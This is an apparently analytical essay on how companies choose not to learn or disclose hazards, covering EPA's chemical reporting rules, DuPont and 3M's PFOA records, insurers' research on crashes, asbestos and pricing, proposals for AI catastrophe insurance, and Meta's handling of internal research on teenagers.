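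Fagin described all these studies as showing a substantial risk, which is probably an overstatement. A company reached the $1 million limit after submitting 167 animal studies and could then add more at no extra cost. EPA could still prosecute it for anything it wrongly left out, so a cautious lawyer would have sent in doubtful cases as well. But several companies did pay the full $1 million, so each must have submitted at least 67 studies.

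The amnesty cannot show how many companies had hidden results on purpose and how many had misread a vague rule. Either way, EPA had been judging chemicals for up to fourteen years without evidence that their makers already had. The total also complicates Wagner's account, because companies had run or collected thousands of studies without any general duty to test, and the main failure for those chemicals was that companies did not report the results.

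### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFOA

PFOA is a detergent-like chemical that DuPont bought from 3M and used from 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. DuPont called it C8. It belongs to a large family of chemicals, known as PFAS, that barely break down in nature and can build up in people's blood.

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, examined 39 industry documents on these chemicals, dating from 1961 to 2006, and compared them with the published science. DuPont and 3M had studied the hazards repeatedly:

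| Year | What the companies' documents record |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Chemicals used in making Teflon enlarge rats' livers, even at low doses |
| 1970 | C8 is highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed |
| 1979 | Two dogs die two days after swallowing a single dose |
| 1981 | Rats exposed to C8 during pregnancy have fetuses with eye changes |
| 1990 | C8 is linked to testicular tumours in rats |
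| 1994 | A 3M plant reports a possible increase in prostate cancer |

In 1978 DuPont's plant doctor found that workers near Teflon production were nearly four times as likely as other employees to have raised liver enzymes, which can be a sign of liver damage. The company sent the samples to two outside laboratories. The laboratories got broadly similar results but defined a normal level differently, and DuPont used the more permissive definition. It then concluded that there was no conclusive evidence that working with C8 caused a health problem.

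Around 1981, DuPont collected information on eight pregnancies among its workers. Two of the babies had birth defects, one with abnormal eyes and a single nostril and the other with abnormal eyes and tear ducts. A third baby had the chemical C8 in its umbilical cord blood. DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8, but in April it told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company.

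Eight pregnancies are too few to prove that C8 caused the defects, but the rat study had also found eye damage, which gave DuPont and 3M a strong reason to study more births. They seem to have done little. A later review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, notes how few in-depth studies the companies carried out in response to such early findings. The companies had been willing to investigate at first, but they may have chosen not to learn more once the early results looked bad.

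Gaber and colleagues concluded that the companies relied less on creating doubt, as tobacco companies had, than on "the production of silence." The documents they studied came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont, so the sample is small and one-sided. The companies also did not keep everything secret. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a study showing that the chemicals were building up in workers' blood, though he reported no ill effects.

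### The penalties of 2005 and 2006

In March 2001 Bilott sent EPA documents that he had obtained through a lawsuit over polluted drinking water. They included the 1981 blood results, the first direct evidence that PFOA passes from a pregnant woman to her fetus. Until then, EPA had seen such evidence only from animals. EPA's settlement memo of December 2005 lists eight violations by DuPont, seven of them under section 8(e), but none for failing to report the birth defects.

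The charge that DuPont had failed to report the 1981 blood results for nearly twenty years carried the largest potential fine, $183.8 million. EPA settled the whole case for $10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained, and DuPont agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. Together the two sums came to less than 2% of the roughly $1 billion a year that DuPont earned from products connected with PFOA.

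EPA settled for so little partly because it might have lost in court. DuPont could argue that the human data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted, and that the law barred penalties for violations more than five years old. If a judge had counted only the last five years, the maximum penalty for the blood results would have fallen to $16.6 million.

The 1991 amnesty, which was meant to bring old studies to light, made it harder for EPA to prove another charge, that DuPont had failed to report contaminated tap water. By then DuPont knew that the water near its plant contained more PFOA than the company's own safety guideline allowed. EPA alleged that in late June 1991 DuPont began to consider whether it had to report this. DuPont decided that it did not, and in early July it joined the amnesty. EPA had just withdrawn part of its guidance on reporting widespread contamination,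 and in 1996 it promised not to seek penalties over contamination data that predated new guidance, which did not appear until 2003. DuPont argued that the promise protected it, and EPA admitted that it might recover nothing on this charge.

EPA's case against DuPont led other companies to submit significantly more section 8(e) reports after the agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. The settlement also required DuPont to spend $5 million on independent laboratory studies of whether nine of its products break down into PFOA.

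3M came forward earlier and paid less. According to a timeline by the campaign group EWG, it told EPA in 1998 that PFOS, a related chemical that it used in Scotchgard, builds up in blood. In 1999 it agreed to audit its compliance with the act. EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) records a penalty of $1,521,481 for 244 violations that 3M had disclosed voluntarily, or about $6,200 each. They included late reports of substantial risk and failures to notify EPA of new chemicals. 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and EPA made findings on only ten of the violations.

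It is unclear whether fear of regulation kept DuPont silent in 1981, since Gaber and colleagues quote no document from that year that gives it as a reason. Lawsuits eventually cost DuPont far more than the government did, with settlements of $670.7 million for more than 3,500 people. The case does show that a reporting duty can fail for twenty years when the regulator does not know that a study exists.

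### A threatened testing rule and the 2016 reform

Companies were more forthcoming when EPA threatened to make them test. In 1998 the agency launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which asked makers for basic safety data on chemicals produced or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. EPA could propose testing rules for any of these chemicals that nobody volunteered to cover. Companies volunteered to supply data on more than 2,000 of them.

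Wagner attributes the agreement partly to EPA's stronger powers over chemicals made in large quantities, which it could order companies to test without first having evidence of harm. GAO had similarly reported in 1991 that companies sometimes began testing once EPA had proposed a rule. A company that expects to have to test anyway gains little from ignorance, and by volunteering it can influence the timetable and share the cost with other makers.

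The Challenge is weaker evidence that companies will look for serious hazards. It asked for screening data, which can miss harm that takes years to appear. Companies could also use old studies or results from similar chemicals, so a large number of volunteers does not mean as many new tests.

In 2016, Congress made it easier for EPA to require testing by passing the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA can now require tests when it needs information to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It can do so by order instead of through the longer process of making a rule. It must also decide on each new chemical before a company may start production, and it must impose restrictions if it has too little information to judge the risk.

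Since the reform, missing data can count against the maker of a new chemical. But American law still does not require a standard set of tests for every new chemical, whereas Europe requires safety data before sale. Older chemicals can usually stay on the market while EPA evaluates them.

Section 8(e) remains in force, but the public has not always been able to see the reports. The Intercept found that companies had kept submitting them but EPA had posted only one since January 2019, leaving unpublished reports on more than 1,200 chemicals. EPA said in early 2022 that it would start publishing them again.

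### Formaldehyde and the uses of bad news

The chemical industry has also paid for research that linked one of its own products to cancer in rats, and made the results public. In 1974, as Congress was debating the bill that became the 1976 act, a group of chemical companies founded the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology. The institute commissioned a two-year study of formaldehyde, which manufacturers used in plywood glue, insulation and many other products. For six hours a day, rats breathed either clean air or air containing one of three concentrations of the gas. By 1979, some of the rats breathing the highest concentration, about 14 parts per million, had developed nasal cancer. The institute told the government and later published the results.

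The timing of the institute's founding fits defensive research, though the companies may have had other reasons for founding it. Formaldehyde makers disputed what the study implied, arguing that rats were a poor guide to the risk for people, who usually breathed much lower concentrations. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission relied partly on the study to ban formaldehyde foam insulation, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban the following year, partly because it considered one rat experiment too weak a basis for estimating the risk. Lyndon and Wagner may therefore overstate how much a single bad result damages a product.

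Companies sometimes want stricter rules for their own products. Perlman's *For Safety or Profit?* uses a formal model and evidence on national health and safety standards to show when companies will seek such rules, and how they can get them by choosing what information to give the regulator. For example, a pesticide maker whose patent is about to expire will soon face cheap copies. If it has a newer, patented pesticide ready, it may gain by giving the regulator evidence against the old one. DuPont was in a similar position in 1986 with its substitutes for CFCs.

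This kind of openness depends on what the company has to sell. The same pesticide maker would have had a reason to keep quiet about the hazard while its patent protected the product, and it may also keep quiet about any hazards of the replacement. A regulator can use such evidence but should not take it as a sign that the company reports everything it finds.

### Why PFOA turned out differently

A strict rule on PFOA in the 1980s would have threatened an important business for DuPont, which had no profitable replacement ready. An internal report recommended looking for less toxic alternatives in 1994, thirteen years after the company had learned about the workers' babies. American manufacturers did not finish removing PFOA from their products and emissions until 2015.

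The formaldehyde findings also affected the many companies that made or used the chemical. Those companies had paid a separate institute to do the research, so no single manager could easily suppress the results. By contrast, two companies held the PFOA results, which concerned identifiable workers and neighbours who might sue if they learned of them.

The companies in the High Production Volume Challenge knew which chemicals EPA was asking about and what would probably happen if they refused. For most of the time that DuPont held its blood results, EPA did not know enough about PFOA to ask. When the agency requested all known toxicity information in 1997, DuPont left the 1981 results out of its reply. An order to run new tests would not have revealed those results either. EPA would have needed to search the company's files, and it eventually gained access only because a private lawsuit had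 opened them.

Outside scientists could not easily study PFOA themselves. To follow it through an animal's body, they needed a radioactively labelled version, and Gaber and colleagues note that nobody sold one until at least 1990. Formaldehyde, by contrast, was cheap and common, and any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the rat study.

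## Hazards an insurer pays for and facts it prefers not to hold

DuPont owed nothing to people PFOA made ill unless they sued and won. But an insurer promises in advance to pay for certain harms, so it loses money if it misjudges them. Insurers have therefore funded research on car crashes, storms and factory dust. They have had less reason to find out whether their own prices discriminate unlawfully, because their customers bear the cost of that discrimination until a court or regulator intervenes.

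### Crash tests and climate losses

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. Since 1995 the institute has rated new cars by crashing them into barriers. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, at 40 miles per hour. No federal rule required car makers to pass such a test, and only three of the first eleven cars earned either of the top two ratings. Makers then strengthened their cars, but some did so mainly on the side the institute tested. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well.

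An insurer with a tenth of the market would have little reason to pay for these tests on its own, since most of the savings from safer cars would go to its rivals. Sharing the cost through an institute solves this problem. The institute also has to publish its ratings, because they reduce claims only if car buyers and makers respond to them.

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers against very large losses, took an early interest in the climate. In a 1973 publication, Munich Re, one of the biggest, raised the possibility that a warming atmosphere was affecting flood risk. This was four years before James Black briefed Exxon's executives. Munich Re set up a research group on natural hazards in 1974. Unlike Exxon, it did not sell the fuels responsible, and it would have to pay for some of the damage. But it could also benefit from evidence of greater risk, since a reinsurer can charge more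 when its customers expect worse storms. Reinsurance contracts usually last about a year, so a reinsurer can raise its prices as losses grow and has less need to know the risk fifty years ahead.

### Metropolitan Life and asbestos

An insurer that expects heavy claims can also refuse to cover the risk. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, American and Canadian insurers began refusing to insure asbestos workers soon after 1918. Metropolitan Life, which by 1930 insured more than a fifth of the two countries' working population, investigated the hazard instead.

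Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re Met Life's Motion for Judgment and [Proposed] Statement of Decision*, a trial judge's proposed ruling from 2008, uses company papers to reconstruct Metropolitan Life's competing interests. The insurer lost money when insured workers died young, but it also wanted to sell group policies to their employers. It used its work on industrial health to attract those employers, which gave it a reason to keep them happy.

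According to Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel's *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, representatives of the asbestos industry asked the insurer Metropolitan Life in 1929 whether the dust was harmful. Metropolitan Life X-rayed 126 workers from five American plants, all of whom had worked in the industry for more than three years. It diagnosed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 67 of them and classed another 39 as doubtful. In March 1931 Anthony Lanza, a doctor at the insurer, sent the results to Johns-Manville, a leading asbestos company that ran one of the plants. He promised not to publicise them without the companies' consent. A second study, of Canadian mines and mills, also found considerable asbestosis, but Metropolitan Life never published it.

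In late 1934 the insurer prepared to publish the American study and sent the proofs to Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville's lawyers asked for changes, including two that affected how dangerous asbestos seemed compared with silica, a mineral dust that causes the lung disease silicosis.

| Statement | 1931 report | 1934 proofs | Published version, 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis appears milder than silicosis | Included | Left out | Restored |
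| Asbestos may cause disease more readily than another dust | Included, compared with silica | Included, compared with granite dust | Left out |

One of the lawyers gave a pending law as a reason. New Jersey legislators were considering adding asbestosis to the diseases for which employers had to compensate workers. Johns-Manville had told them that asbestosis was substantially different from silicosis, and the lawyer did not want an official-looking report to suggest otherwise. Few company documents connect a change in research so directly to regulatory threat. Lawsuits also mattered. Workers across the country were suing employers over dust diseases, and Lanza had earlier complained that the suits kept him from printing the asbestos material.

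The lawyers may not have needed to change Lanza's mind about the disease's severity. The statement that asbestosis was milder came from his own 1931 report, and *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* (1997) cites documents suggesting that he and a colleague believed it. The deletion is harder to defend. The judge found that Johns-Manville had offered no medical or scientific justification for the changes, and that the insurer made them because the company asked.

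### A price gap that the records do not show

Insurers have less reason to investigate when the harm comes from their own pricing. Suppose a life insurer sets its prices by credit score, charging $400 a year to customers with high scores and $600 to those with low scores. Suppose also that white customers are more likely to have high scores, and that the insurer never records anyone's race.

| | High score ($400) | Low score ($600) | Average price |
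|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 white customers | 700 | 300 | $460 |
| 1,000 Black customers | 400 | 600 | $520 |
| All 2,000 customers | 1,100 | 900 | $490 |

Black customers pay $60 more on average, but the insurer's records contain only the bottom row. That row would look the same if 550 people in each group had high scores and there were no gap. Neither the insurer nor a regulator can tell the two situations apart without some information about race.

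The gap is not necessarily unfair, because insurers normally charge more for higher risks. If customers with low scores cost the insurer $200 a year more in claims, their higher price matches their risk. If they cost only $50 more, risk explains $15 of the $60 gap, and the other $45 needs a different justification. An investigator therefore needs claims data as well as data on race.

Insurers have some legitimate reasons not to ask about race. American life insurers once recorded it to charge Black customers more, and in 2002 Metropolitan Life settled claims over such policies it had sold decades earlier. Some states have restricted questions about race, and customers might reasonably distrust an insurer that asked.

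But not asking about race also protects an insurer from evidence against it. An insurer that nobody has accused gains little by showing that its prices are fair, while proof of a racial gap in prices could bring fines, refunds and lawsuits. This resembles case A of the model, so the missing data on race may reflect strategic ignorance.

### Colorado's attempt to require testing

In 2021 Colorado passed a law to make insurers look for such gaps. It bars them from using outside consumer data, or algorithms built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other characteristics, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). According to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, the law also directs the state's insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers can show that they comply. A worse outcome for one group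 can count as unfair under the law if it exceeds what differences in losses and costs reasonably justify.

In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a testing rule for life insurers, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. It has separate sections on testing which applicants an insurer approves, what it charges them, and the individual variables it uses. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) explained that because insurers lack data on race, they would have to estimate it from names and locations using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG).

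The method starts with a surname and updates the odds with each further clue. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, leaving out other groups for simplicity. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 40 to 60. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds become 80 to 60. If the applicant also lives in an area with three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the odds become 240 to 60, or an 80% chance that the applicant is Black. The calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

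Wrong guesses about race can make a real gap look smaller. If the life insurer sorted its 2,000 customers this way and randomly misplaced 20% of each group, it would measure a gap of $36 instead of $60. Errors related to where people live could instead exaggerate the gap, because an address may affect both the price and the guess about race.

Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, called the detail in an earlier Colorado draft rule "unworkable," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. He argued that the required information would not support useful analysis and that the rules would discourage innovation. In June 2024 the association offered its own draft of the testing rule, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

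Five years after the law passed, Colorado still had no final testing rule. Its separate rule on how insurers must manage these data and algorithms took effect for life insurers in 2023, and the regulator extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. That rule requires insurers to describe their tests for unfair discrimination. But according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a bulletin that the regulator reissued in June 2026 excuses life, car and health insurers from doing so until the regulator adopts a testing rule.

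The ban on unfair discrimination still applies while a testing rule is unfinished, so a cautious insurer may want to test anyway. But it wouldn't know what result would satisfy the regulator, and a bad result could become evidence against it. Insurers may therefore have a reason to wait until the rule is finished.

### California's rule on wildfire models

Regulation can also restrict how insurers use research that already exists. For 30 years California made insurers base the wildfire part of their home insurance prices on past losses, not on catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the damage from each. The state allowed such models for earthquakes and the fires that follow them, according to PIA Western Alliance, an association of insurance agents. The California Department of Insurance acknowledged in *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians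 who need it most* (2025) that every other state allowed wildfire models.

Past losses can be a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes, and each year there is a 2% chance of a fire that causes $50 million of damage. The average loss is $1 million a year, or $1,000 per home. A 20-year record has about a 67% chance of containing no such fire, in which case a price based only on that record would include nothing for it. If the record contained one fire, the same method would add $2,500 per home. A good model would estimate a cost of about $1,000 per home in both cases, and more if a warmer climate made fires more likely.

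Insurers still learned about wildfire risk under the old rule, because they could use a model to decide which homes to refuse, even though they could not use it to set prices for the homes they accepted. Demand from other states also gave modelling companies a reason to continue their research.

California changed the rule in late 2024. Insurers may now use wildfire models that the state has reviewed, but major companies must commit to selling more policies in high-risk areas. The models must account for precautions taken by homeowners and communities, according to the California Department of Insurance's *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024). This gives modelling companies a reason to study which precautions work. By August 2025 the department had cleared three models.

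Consumer groups worried that the public would be unable to check the research behind its insurance bills. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Home Insurance Market 'In Chaos,' Says Former Insurance Chief* reported that the draft rule would require anyone who helped review a model to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Modelling companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, since rivals could copy a published model, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find.

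So far, the change may have done more to raise prices than to expand coverage. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog estimated that insurers had committed to 12,189 new policies since January 2025 (Sumagaysay 2026, *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*). They had requested or obtained $571 million in price increases under the new rules. Only five of the ten companies seeking increases had promised to sell more policies, though some of the others said they already met the state's target. The department called these figures incomplete and premature but had not published its own. In November 2026 Californians elected a new commissioner, Jane Kim, who campaigned for a publicly run wildfire insurance plan (Ding 2026, *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*).

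### Would insurers investigate AI risks?

If insurers study the hazards they pay for, requiring AI companies to buy insurance might lead to more research on AI risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) develops this argument in detail. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the article.

His argument starts with harms that cost more than the company responsible can pay. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $50 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. Research that halves the risk would save the company $5 million a year. An insurer that had to pay the full $50 billion would save $25 million a year from the same research.

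Such an insurer could inspect the company, lower its premium for better precautions, and fund safety research. It might even lobby for stricter rules. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning a company may take less care once someone else will pay. The public is safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, which they do not always do. Trout notes that some insurers have charged too little to win customers and others have encouraged clients to hide information.

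If the policy covered only the first $5 billion of damage, halving the risk would save the insurer just $2.5 million a year, so it would have less reason to pay for the research than the uninsured company had. No ordinary insurer could promise to cover the largest AI disasters in full, so insurers may have too little reason to study the harms that most worry the public.

Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that injure outsiders, because customers already press companies to address smaller risks and faulty products. He recommends a law requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A single insurer would keep more of the benefit from its safety research, much as car insurers do by sharing a crash-test institute. The law would also stop a company from using an insurer that it alone owns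 and that covers only its own risks. Trout does not expect this arrangement to arise without government action.

Metropolitan Life's history also suggests that an insurer might learn a lot about AI risks and still let its clients decide what to publish. An insurer with only a few large clients can hardly afford to lose one, and an insurer jointly owned by the companies it investigates would answer to them.

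Lawyers might also advise an AI insurer not to look too closely at the companies it covers, because an insurer that never inspects a company has less to explain in court. The Alameda County judge concluded that Metropolitan Life, by studying dust and advising on it, had taken on a duty to Johns-Manville's workers that lasted into the early 1950s. The worker in the case started in 1959, after that duty had ended, but the judge still held the insurer responsible for helping Johns-Manville to deceive and harm its workers. That part of the ruling depended on more than the insurer's research.

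Many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims by people they injure. Insurers had asked for the exclusions, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, a lawyer quoted by the trade publication Carrier Management (2026) was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Some insurers go further and exclude any loss involving AI, according to *The AI Coverage Gap* by the law firm Lathrop GPM.

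Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that other policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional mistakes, may still cover some of the AI losses that these exclusions rule out. The exclusions mainly concern businesses that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how insurers would treat a frontier lab.

An insurer that excludes AI losses has no AI claims to reduce and no claims data to learn from. The earlier refusal to insure asbestos workers similarly protected insurers without making the factories safer. But businesses that lose this cover may want separate AI policies, and the companies that sell those policies will have to estimate the risks. They may keep the estimates private, because an insurer that judges a risk better than its rivals can use that knowledge to choose customers and set prices.

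## Research stopped or kept inside after leaks and lawsuits: Meta

In September 2021, the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave the press and Congress internal studies on teenagers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta kept studying harm after the leak but guarded the work more closely and, according to some researchers, gave lawyers much more say in it. Those researchers also accuse the company of choosing not to learn about dangers to children.

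### What the leaked studies measured

Many of the leaked findings came from surveys in which teenagers described how Instagram affected them. School districts suing Meta summarised these surveys in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Their lawyers wrote it to win a case, but they quoted many figures from Meta's own files. In May and October 2019, Meta surveyed 30,000 Instagram users about bad experiences, and teenagers reported significantly more than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas. In a separate study that included a survey of 2,503 users, one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

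Some of the percentages are easy to misread. Of the teenagers who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram. If half of all teenagers had felt unattractive, those who said it started on Instagram would be about 20% of all teenagers.

The surveys also could not show that Instagram caused the feelings, because a teenager cannot know how she would have felt without it. After the leak, Meta published annotated versions of the slides that stressed limits like this. The districts call this an attempt to obscure the findings, and some of the researchers were angry. One complained that the company was "throwing us under the bus". Another employee accepted that Meta had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for users' bad experiences.

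### How executives responded to the leak

The Wall Street Journal first reported on Meta's research on teenagers on September 14, 2021. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emailed senior colleagues to ask whether the company should change how it researched social issues. The email became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico, according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a Verge article reposted by Digitpatrox. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study these issues and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought that Meta deserved praise for its research and that the media instead used the findings against it.

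His colleagues did not want to stop the research. Javier Olivan, a vice president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. That limit would be hard to apply to a new hazard, because the company would need research to find the correlation. Guy Rosen, another executive, listed options ranging from centralising the teams on sensitive topics to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives chose to centralise, which would give Meta more control over who saw the work.

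In response to the email's release, Meta said it was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to introduce protections such as special accounts for teenagers.

### Research on children in virtual reality

On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the restrictions had gone much further (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2026). Jason Sattizahn had studied safety on Meta's virtual reality headsets, and Cayce Savage had studied the headsets' youngest users. Both testified that lawyers began to control sensitive research after Haugen's leak.

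Meta practiced strategic ignorance if the account in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) is right. According to Sattizahn, lawyers rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. They changed others so that researchers would collect less incriminating information, ruled out certain analyses, edited reports and decided who inside the company could read them. He testified that lawyers told him dozens of times that an outside audit might discover what Meta knew.

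One of Sattizahn's examples came from Germany, where Meta was about to resume headset sales after a two-year break over its handling of user data. He believed that the company wanted a study on record showing that the product was safe there, though nobody told him so. During an interview with a German family, a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine. According to Sattizahn, Meta then told the researchers to delete their notes and recordings.

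Savage's main example was Project Horton, a plan to find out the real ages of headset users. Meta's chief technology officer had approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but the company cancelled it without giving Savage a reason. American privacy law requires companies to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Savage inferred that better age data would have forced Meta to close so many accounts that its usage figures would have fallen noticeably.

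Meta called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to Fox News. It denied any blanket ban on research with young people and said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. It also denied that lawyers edited results. On deletion, it said privacy rules require companies to erase data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn answered that his team had not interviewed the younger boy or recorded anything that identified him, and that the mother had consented.

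The 180 studies show that Meta did not stop doing research, but they do not rebut the whistleblowers' main charge. The whistleblowers never alleged a blanket ban on research, and they had carried out many of those studies themselves. Sattizahn's own survey in January 2023 found that nearly half of headset users had experienced harm, and one in ten had experienced severe harm.

Meta fired Sattizahn in 2024, so he may have a grudge, as the tobacco companies said of Victor DeNoble. But internal messages support part of his account. In October 2025, a D.C. Superior Court judge reviewed four documents from late 2022 and 2023 (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*). In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. A third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign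 research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

The judge ruled that legal privilege did not protect the documents, because there was probable cause to believe Meta had sought the advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

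In California, Meta has won some disputes over privilege and lost another. In January 2026 a judge refused to apply the same exception for suspected crime or fraud to certain documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June a magistrate judge again protected an employee's messages with company lawyers, but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck that those lawyers had urged the company to alter (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). In August the federal judge overseeing the California lawsuits ruled that Meta could not broadly use privilege to stop a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work, though she also questioned whether that work was relevant to the case (Daily Journal, 2026, *Meta judge draws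 line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*). The courts disagree about how far privilege protects such advice, but the cases in both places contain evidence that lawyers asked for changes to research.

### Project Mercury

In November 2025 the school districts' brief revealed Project Mercury, the code name for an experiment that could have tested whether Meta's products caused harm. Meta planned it in late 2019 with the survey company Nielsen. The plan was to ask randomly chosen participants to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with others who carried on as usual. The data would come from surveys, Meta's own logs and participants' phones.

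Choosing at random who is asked to stop makes the two groups similar on average before the experiment starts. If the group asked to stop then feels better than the other group, the request is the likely cause. Surveys like those Haugen leaked cannot show whether Instagram makes people unhappy or unhappy people use Instagram more.

In a pilot study Meta ran, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they compared themselves with others less. Meta then halted the project, saying that bad publicity about the company had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether bad publicity could really explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta kept bad results private and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco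 company that had hidden what it knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Legal Reader reported a fuller reply, in which Stone said Meta had designed the pilot to see whether it could overcome participants' expectations, and that it could not.

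The objection is scientifically reasonable. A drug trial can give half its patients a placebo, but people always know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. However, almost any study that asks people how they feel after quitting has this problem, so it does not explain why Meta neither improved the design nor published the result with a warning. Two missing facts would help to settle Meta's motive: how it judged that the pilot had failed to overcome expectations, and whether it dropped similar pilots that gave reassuring results.

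The pilot's results date from September 2020, a year before Haugen's leak, so the leak probably didn't affect the decision to stop. But the employee's remark about tobacco shows that a leak was already a worry.

The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked the company whether it could determine if greater use of its platforms by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered no. The Mercury pilot is weak evidence that this answer was false, because the districts describe its participants only as people who stopped using Facebook, not as teenage girls. The 2019 surveys are more relevant, because teenagers had told Meta that Instagram made them anxious and depressed. Stone rejected the districts' allegations in general, saying they relied on "cherry-picked quotes".

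### Studies that continued

Meta kept studying teenagers and compulsive use after the leak. The school districts' brief describes three large projects:

| Year | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Survey and interviews with more than 1,000 mental health clinicians | 85% of the American clinicians thought social media could be addictive |
| 2023 | Study following 4,000 American teenagers over a school year | In early results, 37% reported habitual or unintended use of Instagram, and 28% had trouble controlling their use |
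| 2023 | Survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | Nearly 40% of the teenagers reported habitual or unintended use of Instagram, and 20% had trouble controlling it |

According to the districts, Meta never disclosed the results of either 2023 study. The school-year study began only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute about it. One employee did not want to give the study a catchy acronym, because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked.

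Meta did publish research on another subject, releasing studies in 2023 of social media and the 2020 American election that its staff had designed with outside academics. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company had no authority to restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the work trustworthy but described it to Tech Policy Press as "independence by permission". Meta had accepted the terms before the leak, much as Exxon had promised two Columbia University scientists that they could publish their tanker results. Such a promise protects a study already under way but does not oblige the company to start another.

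### The trials and settlements of 2026

Plaintiffs used Meta's research mainly to show what the company knew. The school districts argued that Meta had a duty to warn families and schools about risks it had found. New Mexico argued that publishing the findings would have corrected misleading statements about safety.

Zuckerberg testified in February at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict children. In March, jurors in New Mexico watched recorded testimony in which he played down many of Meta's internal findings, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. In May, Meta and other companies settled the first of the school districts' cases shortly before trial, according to Ortutay's *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (2026).

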